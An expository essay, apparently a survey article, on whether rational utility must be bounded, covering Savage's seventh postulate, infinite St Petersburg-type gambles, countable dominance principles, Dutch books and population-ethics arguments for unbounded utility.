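This reasoning doesn't treat infinity as a number, but it does assume that the full game is at least as good as every shortened version, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions do not guarantee. The online essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* constructs preferences that satisfy all the conditions, even for infinite gambles, but give some infinite gambles values unrelated to their expected utility. For example, a person might value Menger's game at 5 and therefore prefer the version that stops after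 six tosses, which has an expected utility of 6, even though the full game never pays less. Few people would accept such preferences to keep unbounded utility. The essay concludes that anyone who ranks both finite and infinite gambles by expected utility must have a bounded utility function.

### Savage's seventh postulate

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) closes the gap with an explicit axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, such as "an umbrella if it rains, sunglasses if it doesn't". Savage assumed that people can rank all such rules, including those nobody could ever carry out.

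Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, sets out Savage's seven postulates and proves what follows from them. The first requires a complete and consistent ranking of acts. The second requires that a choice between two acts not depend on states in which both have the same consequence. The sixth is roughly that the states can be divided so finely that changing an act's consequence in any one part will not reverse a strict preference, so there are events with every probability between 0 and 1. Together, the first six postulates imply that people rank acts with finitely many consequences by expected utility.

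The seventh postulate extends this to all acts. If someone prefers every painting in a gallery to a certain bicycle, they cannot prefer the bicycle to a painting picked at random. In general, if each consequence of one act, taken for certain, is better than a second act, then the second act is not better than the first. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better", and when the acts are compared only within a particular event. Fishburn calls this an obvious dominance condition.

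It also forces utility to be bounded. Fishburn's proof, with some illustrative numbers added, goes like this.

1. Suppose that utility has no upper bound. Divide the states into events with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Let act f have consequences with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on in those events. This is Menger's game again, and Savage's theory includes it because it includes every act.
2. Act f is better than any sure consequence. Take one with a utility of 10. If f's prizes are capped at a utility of 1,024, it has finitely many consequences and an expected utility of 11, so the capped act is better than the sure thing. By the seventh postulate, f is at least as good as the capped act, because wherever they differ f gives something better than the cap. For a better sure consequence, a higher cap will do.
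3. Let act g be the same as f, except that it gives a utility of 3 instead of 2 in the event with probability ½. By the same reasoning, g is better than any sure consequence.
4. Acts f and g must therefore be equally good. Since f is better than every consequence of g, the seventh postulate implies that g is not better than f. Since g is better than every consequence of f, it also implies that f is not better than g.
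5. But g is better than f, because it gives a better consequence half the time and the same consequence otherwise.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so utility must have an upper bound. The same argument with ever worse consequences shows that utility must also have a lower bound. Unlike Menger's version, the proof involves no ticket and no price, so Peters's objection does not apply to it.

When Savage wrote the book, he thought his postulates allowed utility to be unbounded, and he stated his theorem only for acts whose utilities are bounded. Fishburn recalls that he and Savage discovered some years later, while working together on a related theory, that the postulates in fact require utility to be bounded. Savage acknowledged the result in a footnote to his second edition in 1972, a year after Arrow had published the same finding for a similar set of axioms. Savage therefore didn't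 choose his postulates to produce a bound, but he evidently found them convincing before he knew everything they ruled out.

Giving up the seventh postulate would remove the contradiction, but the other six place too few constraints on preferences among acts with infinitely many consequences, even for people whose utility is bounded. Most theorists who wanted to keep unbounded utility therefore looked for another way to avoid the contradiction.

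### Leaving some acts unranked

Economists had practical reasons to resist the result. T. M. Ryan complained in 1974 that it seemed to rule out "many of the most convenient forms" of utility function, including the logarithm. Arrow, replying in the same journal, admitted that Menger's conclusion "clearly meets with a good deal of resistance", but he did not change his mind. Peters reports that in 2009 Arrow still credited Menger with a deeper understanding of the problem.

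One way to keep the logarithm is to restrict the theory to gambles with finite expected payouts. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, such a gamble on positive wealth cannot have an infinitely high expected log utility. The restriction excludes Menger's game, which has an infinite expected payout. But it is stricter than necessary, since it also excludes the original St Petersburg game, which is worth only $4 under logarithmic utility.

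Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, found a more general solution for gambles with known probabilities. His axioms apply to a chosen collection of gambles, which can include some with infinitely many outcomes. They hold exactly when people rank all the gambles in the collection by expected utilities that are finite. The axioms allow utility to be unbounded, as long as the collection excludes gambles like Menger's.

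Extending Savage's theory to unbounded utility took longer. Toulet (1986), in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, dropped the assumption that people can rank every act against every other. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, agreed that this postulate was at fault and showed that no other needs to change. In his version, people must be able to rank all acts with finitely many consequences, but only some of the others.

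Wakker uses a condition called truncation-continuity to separate the acts that expected utility can handle from the rest. Roughly, capping an act's prizes at a high enough level should make as little difference as one likes. Suppose that heads on toss n brings a utility of n instead of 2^n. The expected utility is 2, and capping the prizes at a utility of 10 lowers it by only about 0.002. In Menger's game, a cap at any level reduces an infinite expected utility to a finite one, so the game violates the condition. Step 1 of Fishburn's proof then fails, because people no longer have to rank act f. Wakker's theory still covers normal distributions and many others that statisticians use routinely, which are hard to fit into a theory with bounds because they have no largest or smallest value.

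Kennaway, in the online essay *Utility need not be bounded*, also revises Savage's axioms, and compares the problem to measuring the area under a curve. Mathematicians define area for simple curves, extend the definition to others by taking limits, and accept that some curves have no area, without concluding that numbers must be bounded. Kennaway's axioms build up from finite games in the same way. Any preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates also satisfy these axioms, as do some preferences with unbounded utility. The axioms admit the St Petersburg game, with infinite utility, as what Kennaway calls a second-class citizen. They entirely exclude a game whose utilities alternate between losses and gains, −2, +4, −8, +16 and so on, because its expected utility would be −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which never settles on a value.

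A reader of the essay objected that this makes the problem too easy, because people can imagine being offered the alternating game, may give the offer some small probability of being genuine, and have preferences about it. Kennaway answered that the new axioms exclude less than Savage's, which exclude every game with unbounded utilities. This is true but does not fully meet the objection. Someone with bounded utility can still rank every game with money prizes, including one that alternates between ever larger debts and ever larger fortunes, whereas someone with unbounded utility may be unable to rank even replying to the offer. If there is one chance in a trillion that the offer is genuine, the expected utility of replying is also undefined, because multiplying a sum that does not converge by a trillionth does not make it converge. Kennaway gives such offers essentially no credence and treats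 them as outside the scope of utility theory.

An older theory, developed by Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, avoids the problem differently. In their system, people have preferences about how the world might be, but cannot assemble new gambles at will. Every prospect has a finite utility, but utilities need not have an upper or lower limit. Kennaway notes in *Utility need not be bounded* that the St Petersburg game cannot occur in this system, though the tamer game that pays a utility of n can. Jeffrey's remark that no bank could cover the prizes would count equally against both games.

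These alternatives are consistent, so Savage's postulates prove only that nobody with unbounded utility can have a ranking of every conceivable act that obeys all seven. They do not prove that a rational person's utility is bounded. Wakker considers the demand for such a ranking the most questionable assumption in decision theory, and it is hard to see why having no view about an impossible game would make a person irrational. Defenders of bounds can reply that their theory gives an answer in every case, which is an advantage if such games have any chance of being offered.

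### Aumann's long and happy life

In a 1977 comment on the St Petersburg debate, Robert Aumann gave another argument for bounds, which does not involve infinite gambles. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes the argument as follows. Let immediate death have a utility of 0 and a long and happy life a utility of 1. If utility has no upper bound, some outcome has a utility of more than a billion. Someone assured of a long and happy life should then trade it for a one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome, with immediate death otherwise. The same goes for any other chance above zero, provided the outcome is good enough. Aumann thought this very unreasonable.

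The gamble has only two outcomes, so Wakker's restriction on Savage's acts does not rule it out. Wakker notes that Aumann had questioned in 1962 whether people can rank everything, but Aumann's 1977 argument does not require them to. It rests on a judgment about a single trade, which people who accept unbounded utility may not share. They can also doubt whether anyone can imagine an outcome a billion times better than a long and happy life clearly enough to judge the trade.

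For money, at least, no one could offer the extreme gambles that log utility recommends. Suppose someone with $100,000 considers a gamble that will leave them with $1 in 999 cases out of 1,000. Under log utility, the gamble is worth taking only if the remaining case leaves them with at least $10^5,000, but the world's total wealth is only about $10^15.

Lehmann points out that the argument works against unbounded utility but not against infinite utility. If a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better, no prize is worth risking it for. However, Lehmann also gives the example of a patient with only weeks to live, who can have an operation that will bring either a long and happy life or death on the operating table. Because the long life has infinite utility, the patient should choose the operation however small the chance of success, which violates continuity. Lehmann does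 not think this would be irrational. But his solution requires a best possible outcome, which most people who hold that utility is unbounded would deny exists.

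## The case for bounds from dominance and from choices over time

Savage's postulates require a ranking of every conceivable act, so people with unbounded utility can avoid the contradiction by having no view about the St Petersburg game. But many people would have a view, such as preferring a ticket to $100. Several arguments for bounds are based on what happens when someone acts on such preferences, first in a pair of choices and then in an endless series.

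### A gamble better than all its prizes

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every extra dollar equally. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected value. She also respects dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. A St Petersburg game that stops after n tosses is worth n dollars to her, and the full game dominates it for every n, so she prefers a ticket for the full game to any sum of money.

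Yet the ticket can only pay a finite sum of money. The philosophers Hájek and Nover joke that "all the payoffs are below average". Lin knows before the first toss that she would rather keep the ticket than have whatever it pays, so any result will disappoint her.

Adding an infinitely good outcome doesn't give the ticket a fair price either. Suppose Lin has something she values above every finite sum, such as true love. She should refuse to trade it for a ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum. So anything she could give for the ticket is worth either less or more than the ticket.

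### Swapping one ticket for another

So far Lin's preferences are only peculiar, but Russell and Isaacs then describe a situation where those preferences cost her money. She owns ticket A, and a stranger offers her ticket B plus $100 in exchange for it. Ticket B is for an identical game with a different coin. To make the trade, Lin would have to travel to the stranger's house, and the round trip costs $50.

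1. Before leaving, Lin compares her options. If she stays at home, she has A. If she goes and trades, she has B and a net gain of $50. The tickets are alike, so she sets off.
2. On the stranger's porch, she reads on her phone that coin B first landed heads on the fourth toss. Ticket B is worth $16.
3. The trade would now give her $116 for A. She prefers A to any sum of money, so she goes home without knocking.
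4. She still has A, but she has spent $50. If she had never left, she would have A and the $50.

Lin would have turned back even if ticket B had paid a trillion dollars, so the result isn't due to bad luck with coin B. Going and then refusing to trade leaves her worse off than staying at home however the two coins land, so it is a dominated strategy. Lin doesn't have to think the two tickets equally good for this to happen. If she does not prefer B plus $50 to A, she must prefer A plus $50 to B, and the same thing would happen if she started with B.

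A more far-sighted Lin would predict her change of mind and stay at home. But Russell and Isaacs have a second story in which foresight costs her money. This time the stranger is on the way to Lin's house, and she can pay $50 to call off the visit. If the stranger comes, Lin will learn what ticket A has paid. She can then keep A or pay $100 to exchange it for B.

Lin knows that whatever ticket A has paid, once she hears the amount she will want to swap A for B, even at a cost of $100. Before hearing it, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays the $50 to prevent the visit. She could instead have let the stranger in, listened and kept ticket A, which would certainly have left her $50 better off.

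Someone with log utility values an unplayed ticket for Menger's game above any sum of money, so they would behave in the same way with two such tickets, provided the fees were small compared with their wealth.

### The countable sure-thing principle

Savage described a businessman who is considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy it if the Republican won and also if the Democrat won, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and he knew of almost no other principle of decision "that finds such ready acceptance". It applies to any finite number of possible events.

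Russell and Isaacs extend the sure-thing principle to infinite lists of events. Their countable sure-thing principle is that if one option is at least as good as another given each of countably many exclusive and exhaustive events, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better given one of those events, and that event has positive probability, it is better overall.

Lin cannot satisfy this principle. Whichever toss of coin A is the first to land heads, ticket A is worth a finite sum and Lin prefers ticket B, so by the principle B is better than A. The same reasoning about the possible results for coin B implies that A is better than B.

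People with unbounded utility can also lose money by following the principle. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man called Bill who values money as Lin does and owns a lottery ticket that will pay $1, $2, $4 or some higher power of two. Each prize above $2 is twice as large as the one before and three quarters as likely, so the expected payout is infinite. Bill can pay a cent to exchange his ticket for a second one, which has a 3/7 chance of paying twice as much as the first and a 4/7 chance of paying half as much. (If the first pays $1, the second pays $2.) Whatever the first ticket pays, the second is worth at least 8/7 as much on average, so Bill swaps. But whatever the second ticket pays, the first is also worth at least 8/7 as much on average, so Bill pays another cent to swap back and ends up with his original ticket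 and two cents less.

Russell and Isaacs defend the countable principle by arguing that some of the best arguments for Savage's finite version support it equally well. People who violate the finite principle can end up with dominated strategies just because they learn something, as Lin does. They can also prefer to know less. The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that someone who maximizes expected utility never does better, on average, by refusing free information, but this is not true of people who violate the principle. They may also reject good advice. If a friend with the same beliefs and values as Lin had seen how coin B landed and could tell her only whether to trade, Lin should surely want to follow this advice. But before she sets out, she would rather commit to trading than be guided by it.

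None of these arguments depends on how many things a person might learn. Even looking out of a window answers a question with infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs are not addressing philosophers such as Lara Buchak, who reject even the finite principle. They also concede that some arguments for the finite principle, including those about the long run, are harder to extend. So their case is strongest against people who accept Savage's principle because violating it leads to foreseeable losses.

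One could resist the argument by denying that such losses are a sign of irrationality. Philosophers such as Brian Hedden hold that standards of rationality apply only moment by moment. On this view, Lin on the porch and Lin at home are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still do badly as a pair. Russell and Isaacs reply that this view also undermines the argument from foreseeable losses in finite cases, so it gives no reason to accept one principle and reject the other. That seems correct, although someone who holds the moment-by-moment view may be willing to give up the argument in both cases. Russell and Isaacs also suggest that the argument need not rely on standards that apply over time, since it is enough to ask which plans Lin endorses now.

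### Infinite values that satisfy the principle

Bounded utility is enough to satisfy the countable sure-thing principle, but it is not necessary. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who may go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers whichever gamble gives the higher chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. The aquarium is infinitely better than the park to her, so assigning a single number to each outcome cannot represent her preferences. Yet she never violates the principle, because she compares gambles only by their chances of the aquarium and the park, and neither chance can exceed 1.

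The principle rules out an endless sequence of gambles, each at least twice as good as the one before. The aquarium counts as at least twice as good as the park, compared with staying at home, if a coin toss between the aquarium and home is at least as good as the park. In Maggie's case the doubling soon stops, because nothing is better than a guaranteed trip to the aquarium.

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that the preferences that comply are exactly those that a list of bounded utility functions can represent in order of priority: the first function decides, the second matters only if the first gives a tie, and so on. The list may be infinitely long. Someone could therefore care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. But nobody could consistently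 care infinitely more about each day than about the day before, because no day would have the highest priority. Russell calls the usual demand for a single bounded utility function "an overreaction".

Lehmann's patient, who would accept any chance of a long and happy life however small, has preferences like Maggie's. But the refinement doesn't help logarithmic utility, under which every outcome has a finite value and utility can keep doubling forever as wealth grows. For anyone who also accepts continuity, which Maggie violates, the countable principle again implies a single bounded utility function. Russell and Isaacs are not sure the principle is right, because it conflicts with some reasonable-looking preferences about long lives and about saving large numbers of people.

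### Christiano's impossibility proofs

In 2022, Paul Christiano published several short proofs that make the conflict easier to see. They assume that a person ranks gambles, but not that expected utility determines the ranking. The first is closely related to a paradox by the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas.

Let X₀ be the status quo and let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be outcomes that are each more than twice as good as the last. Utilities of 1, 3, 9 and 27 would do, with 0 for X₀. A coin toss between X₀ and X₂ is then better than X₁, a coin toss between X₀ and X₃ is better than X₂, and so on. Consider the gamble

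G = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₃ + …

where ¼X₁ stands for a one-in-four chance of X₁. The same gamble can take place in two stages:

G = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

The chances of X₀ in the second line are ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, which add up to ½, as in the first line, and the other chances match too. But the second line is better in every term. With probability ½, it gives a coin toss between X₀ and X₁, which is better than the X₀ in the first line. With probability ¼, it gives a coin toss between X₀ and X₂, which is better than X₁, and so on. By a dominance principle for mixtures, the second line is therefore the better gamble. Since both lines describe G, the principle implies that G is better than itself.

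The dominance principle in this proof is the countable sure-thing principle, restated for gambles with known probabilities. Someone might reject it by saying that all gambles with infinite expected utility are equally good, so improving one makes no difference. Christiano finds this hard to accept because it implies indifference between a 99% chance and a 1% chance of a billion years of torture, if each gamble gives a St Petersburg ticket otherwise.

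A second proof shows that some such indifference is the price of a weaker dominance principle. It assumes only that if each part of one mixture is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, the whole is at least as good. It also assumes that having only a chance of something good is worse than having it for sure. This time each probability is two thirds of the one before:

H = ⅓X₀ + 2/9 X₁ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₃ + …

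Replacing X₁ with X₀ makes the gamble no better, so H is at least as good as

5/9 X₀ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₃ + … = 1/9 X₀ + 8/27(½X₀ + ½X₂) + 16/81(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

The coin tosses in parentheses are better than X₁, X₂ and so on. H is therefore at least as good as

K = 1/9 X₀ + 8/27 X₁ + 16/81 X₂ + 32/243 X₃ + …

But H is the same as a ¾ chance of K, with X₀ otherwise. K is better than X₀, because it has an 8/9 chance of giving something better and never gives anything worse. H must therefore be worse than K, which contradicts the previous result that H is at least as good as K.

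If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, an even weaker principle is enough for a contradiction: if every part of a mixture is at least as good as some fixed outcome, so is the whole mixture, and likewise for "at least as bad". In numbers, let outcomes Y₁ to Y₆ have utilities of 1, −2, 7, −14, 31 and −62, and continue the sequence in the same way. Consider

J = ½Y₁ + ¼Y₂ + ⅛Y₃ + 1/16 Y₄ + 1/32 Y₅ + 1/64 Y₆ + …

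Grouping the outcomes in pairs from the start gives

J = ¾(⅔Y₁ + ⅓Y₂) + 3/16(⅔Y₃ + ⅓Y₄) + 3/64(⅔Y₅ + ⅓Y₆) + …

Every pair has an expected utility of 0. For example, ⅔ × 7 − ⅓ × 14 = 0. Each is exactly as good as the status quo, so J is no better than the status quo. But leaving Y₁ on its own and pairing the rest gives

J = ½Y₁ + ⅜(⅔Y₂ + ⅓Y₃) + 3/32(⅔Y₄ + ⅓Y₅) + …

Now every part has an expected utility of 1. For example, −⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 7 = 1. J is therefore at least as good as Y₁, which is better than the status quo.

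Giving up this last principle would be very strange. Without it, a patient awaiting a diagnosis could know that every possible result will leave her with prospects at least as good as her present state, and still think that her prospects before the diagnosis are worse than her present state. Declaring all infinite gambles equal does not help, because the principle compares J with single outcomes of finite value. The remaining option is to leave J unranked, as Wakker's theory allows. Christiano thinks that someone committed to unbounded utility should go further and stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

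### What the proofs imply for the logarithm

Log utility is unbounded both above and below on positive wealth, so the stronger result applies to it. For someone with $100,000, gamble J would look like this.

| Chance | Change in log utility | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +1 | $271,828 |
| 1/4 | −2 | $13,534 |
| 1/8 | +7 | about $110 million |
| 1/16 | −14 | about 8 cents |
| 1/32 | +31 | about $2.9 × 10^18 |
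| 1/64 | −62 | about $1.2 × 10^−22 |

If nobody can own more than $10^15, the fifth row is impossible. The expected log utility of a gamble is then either finite or minus infinity, never undefined, so the stronger proof no longer works. The first two proofs still work if they use bad outcomes instead of good ones, each more than twice as bad as the last. For someone with $100,000, these outcomes could be ending up with $36,788, $4,979, $12.34 and so on towards zero. Likewise, only the weaker result applies to the root, which is unbounded only above, and to −1/x, which is unbounded only below. If wealth also has a minimum, such as one cent, log utility is bounded on both sides and none of the proofs applies.

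The philosopher Toby Ord is not persuaded that these proofs count for much against unbounded utility. Many theories of choice give outlandish results for the St Petersburg game, just as every theory of population ethics has some outlandish implication, so he considers such results a weak reason to reject a theory. Ord is sympathetic to the sure-thing principle, but notes that it directly implies that the game is better than itself, since an unplayed ticket is better than one that has paid any particular prize. He suspects that the principle should not apply to gambles that are better than all their possible results.

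Christiano answered that the problem with J is its inconsistency, not its strangeness. If good prospects can combine into a bad one, he thinks, the numbers attached to them should no longer be called utilities. He also said his doubts had begun with practical questions, such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress. When he let utility grow in proportion to population, he could not get coherent answers.

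Ord's exemption would cover Lin's tickets and G, but not J, because J is not better than all its possible results. The second grouping makes J at least as good as Y₁, while Y₃ and Y₅ are far better. Someone with log utility on all positive wealth would need a much broader exemption.

### McGee's endless series of bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds individually favorable but that together guarantee a loss. In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee constructed one against unbounded utility. In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild sets out a version in which each bet has an expected gain of 1. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The first four bets pay as follows, in units of utility.

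| Tosses | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Heads, tails | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Heads, heads, tails | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |
| Heads, heads, heads, tails | −1 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −1, after losing 80 on bet 5 |

Bet 2, for example, has one chance in two of losing 4 and one in four of winning 12, so its expected gain is −2 + 3 = 1. The bets continue in the same pattern, and each cancels the win from the one before. If the coin never lands tails, the player loses 1 on the first bet. Anyone who accepts every bet therefore loses 1 for certain.

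A player who stops after ten bets has one chance in 1,024 of winning 11,263 and otherwise loses 1, so the expected gain is 10. Each further bet raises the expected gain by 1 but moves the entire profit to an outcome that is half as likely. If the player accepts all the bets, no outcome yields a profit.

Losing 1 unit of log utility means dividing one's wealth by e. If the payoffs change final log utility by the amounts in the table, a player who starts with $100,000 and accepts every bet will end up with $36,788. After two bets, this player would have a one in four chance of owning about $6 billion. After three, the top prize would have to be about $2.9 × 10^18, more than the world's wealth.

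McGee, quoted in the online essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, admitted that nobody can make infinitely many bets, but he would have found it surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. A reader of the essay objected that a casino able to pay such prizes might be extremely improbable. If each planet is worth 1 unit and the chance that the universe has exactly n planets is 1/2^n, utility is unbounded, but the expected number of planets is only 2. The essay's author replied that this requires a very strange prejudice against large numbers.

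### Choices with no best plan

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that accepting all of McGee's bets is rational, even for someone with unbounded utility. They describe bounding utility to avoid such puzzles as part of a "craven line of retreat", and compare the bets to a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden, and she wants above all to stay. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

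If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, her mistake is to judge them separately. She should choose a whole plan, such as taking the first million pieces. No plan is best, because taking a larger finite number would always be better, but many plans are better than taking everything. Someone offered McGee's bets can likewise accept only the first million. Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, reduces the puzzle to an offer of as many dollars as a person names. The person could always have named a larger number, but that is no reason to refuse to name one.

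A bound on utility prevents McGee's problem, but not every problem with endless choices. In McGee's case, the expected gain from the first n bets is n, while the gain from all of them is −1, and Lopez-Wild traces this mismatch to the lack of a common bound on the payoffs. If all the running totals lay within fixed bounds, the expected gain from the whole series would be the limit of the expected gains from its finite parts, so a series of favorable bets could not produce a certain loss. Eve's problem remains even with bounded utility, because the penalty appears only when she has taken infinitely many pieces. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with a bound of $1, in which someone can exchange 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then for 87.5 cents the next day, and so on without ever collecting.

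This defense of unbounded utility does not help Lin. Russell and Isaacs accept that a person with infinitely many options, each worse than some other, may have to choose a dominated one. But Lin has only three plans (stay, go and trade, or go and keep her ticket), and staying is better than going and keeping the ticket, whatever happens, so they see no such excuse for her.

### Precommitment

Suppose instead that Eve must decide about the pieces one after another. If she can bind herself in advance, she can commit to taking the first million and no more. If she can't, and is sure that her present choice won't affect later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should take each piece as it comes, even though she will lose the Garden. They think she suffers because she can't bind herself, and that none of her choices is irrational. Unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast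 because he expected the Sirens to distort his values, Eve needs to bind herself even though her values never change.

Van der Rijt (2006) adds risk in a story from *The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus*. The Devil offers a man a wager with a 99.9% chance of multiplying his wealth by 100 and a 0.1% chance of losing everything. If the man's utility is the square root of his wealth, accepting raises his expected utility almost tenfold, so he accepts, and does so again each time he wins. He has about a 37% chance of winning 1,000 rounds in a row and about one chance in 22,000 of winning 10,000. If he never stops, he will be ruined with probability 1, although no single wager has infinite expected utility. For other utility functions, the Devil may have to offer a larger prize. Van der Rijt proves that a large enough prize always exists if and only if utility is unbounded above.

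The proof assumes that zero wealth has a utility of 0, which is true of the root but not of the logarithm. Someone with log utility would refuse any chance of losing everything. But if losers keep $1, that player will accept the original wager at any wealth up to about $10^1,998, and beyond that the Devil only has to offer a larger prize. A limit on wealth gives better protection because it ends the game early. Starting from $100,000, five wins would bring the player to $10^15, about as much as the whole world owns, and the chance of winning all five rounds is about 99.5%.

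Lin could also avoid her losses by precommitting to trade in the first story and to keep her ticket in the second. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because Lin would consult decision theory only once, when choosing her plan, and would then have to act against her own preferences. Defenders can reply that the ability to keep a commitment is useful in many situations that don't involve infinite gambles. Precommitment helps the Devil's victim less. Committing to stop after 1,000 rounds would spare him certain ruin, but he would still have about a 63% chance of losing everything. Whatever limit he sets, a longer game would also have a higher expected utility, and playing without a limit would ruin him.

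## The case for unbounded utility

Philosophers who defend unbounded utility mostly concede that it causes trouble with infinite gambles and endless bets. They keep it because they think bounded utility gives worse answers, and in simpler cases. Their examples use lives and years of life rather than money, because money is only a means to other things.

### Lives and lifespans

The basic argument is that there is no largest number of happy people who could exist, and that utility grows without limit as that number grows. The second premise doesn't require total utilitarianism, because it also holds if utility is the square root of the number of lives, as in Goodsell, or the logarithm. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2020) adds that giving priority to the badly off or valuing equality does not by itself make utility bounded.

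A similar argument uses the length of a single life. If doubling the length of a happy life doubles its value, and a life could last for any finite time, then utility is unbounded even with only one person. This version is easier to resist, because a very long life might become so boring that further years add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that it would. Even if it did, that would be no reason to think that new people matter less, because life is new to each of them.

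One objection to the first premise is that the universe has room for only so many people. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, replies that this may be false, and that a theory of choice has to cover that possibility. Anyone who gives some small probability to a universe without such a limit still has to decide how much arbitrarily large populations would be worth.

The main disagreement is about the second premise. A defender of bounded utility can say that each additional happy life makes the world better, but by less than the one before, like the series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never adds up to more than 1.

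### A chocolate bar against 99n lives

Vann McGee, who devised the endless series of bets against unbounded utility, also supplied an argument against bounds. Goodsell retells it with numbers of lives, where McGee had used length of life. Suppose that utility has a ceiling and that n happy lives come very close to it. A fair coin decides between two outcomes, and the choice is between these options:

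| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person exists and gets an extra chocolate bar | 100n people are born; n live happily and 99n die painlessly as babies |
| No Chocolate | One happy person exists | 100n people are born and all live happily |

Let the lone happy life have a utility of 0, and the same life with the chocolate bar a utility of 1. Let n be so large that the outcome with n happy survivors has a utility within ε of the ceiling, where ε is far smaller than 1. On heads, Chocolate is better by 1. On tails, No Chocolate is better by at most ε, because no outcome can have a utility above the ceiling. Chocolate therefore has the higher expected utility, by at least ½ − ε/2. Goodsell finds it ridiculous that a chocolate bar should outweigh an equally likely benefit of 99n lives.

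How large n has to be depends on how the function approaches its ceiling. Suppose that N happy lives have a utility, in chocolate bars, of

10^16 × (1 − e^(−N/10^10)).

The first lives are then worth about a million bars each. By 420 billion lives, utility is within 0.006 bars of the ceiling, so saving another 42 trillion people is worth less than a hundredth of a bar. With the same ceiling and starting value, the function 10^16 × N/(N + 10^10) comes that close only after more than 10^28 lives. A defender of bounds can choose a function that delays the problem, but it eventually arises for every bounded function.

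Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar choice for one person. On heads, option A gives ten billion extra years of happy life and option B gives 10^80. On tails, A brings one hour of misery and B brings two. If the utility of ten billion years is close enough to the upper bound, A is better, because B's extra hour of misery outweighs all its additional happy years.

A floor leads to the reverse problem. Suppose ten billion people will suffer for a year if a coin lands heads, and one person will have an enjoyable day if it lands tails. If utility is already near its floor when ten billion people suffer, then raising their number to 10^80 in exchange for a second enjoyable day on tails would be an improvement. This seems even harder to accept than the case of the happy years. Some people think extra happiness matters less when there is already a lot of it, but few would say the same about suffering.

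Goodsell also gives a version that divides people into groups. Most people would rather have an even chance of saving ten lives than save one for certain. With n groups of ten, one option saves one person from each group for certain, and the other gives an even chance of saving everyone. If the utility of saving n lives is close to the upper bound, the first option has nearly twice the expected utility of the second. Yet the second seems better for each group considered alone.

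This version is less persuasive, because a single coin decides whether every group lives or dies. If each group had its own coin, about half of the groups would survive, and with billions of groups, far more than n people would almost certainly be saved. Someone with a bounded utility function would then choose the coins too. They would refuse only the single coin, which has an even chance of killing everyone, and many people would refuse that as well.

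The chocolate bar argument may also prove more than unboundedness. Suppose that utility is the logarithm of the number of happy lives. Saving 99n people always adds ln 100, or about 4.6, so No Chocolate wins for every n. But saving a fixed number of people, such as a million, adds less as the population grows. If a chocolate bar is worth a millionth of a happy life, then under the logarithm a million lives count for less than the bar once there are more than a trillion people. Under the square root, this happens at about 10^24 people. Anyone who finds it absurd to prefer the bar to a million lives at any population size must reject both functions and let utility grow at least in proportion to the number of lives.

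### Facts that ought not to matter

In 1984 Derek Parfit objected to a version of the view that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. In this version, whether it is good to have a child today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their welfare counts toward the average. Parfit thought it absurd that a couple should need to know about ancient Egypt to decide whether to have children.

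Bounded utility faces a similar objection. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a way to improve the lives of roughly a billion people in extreme poverty. If enough good things have already happened in the distant past or in other galaxies, total utility may be so near its upper bound that helping them would add almost nothing. Wilkinson (2022) similarly argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that if someone denies that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a modest sure one, their rankings will depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

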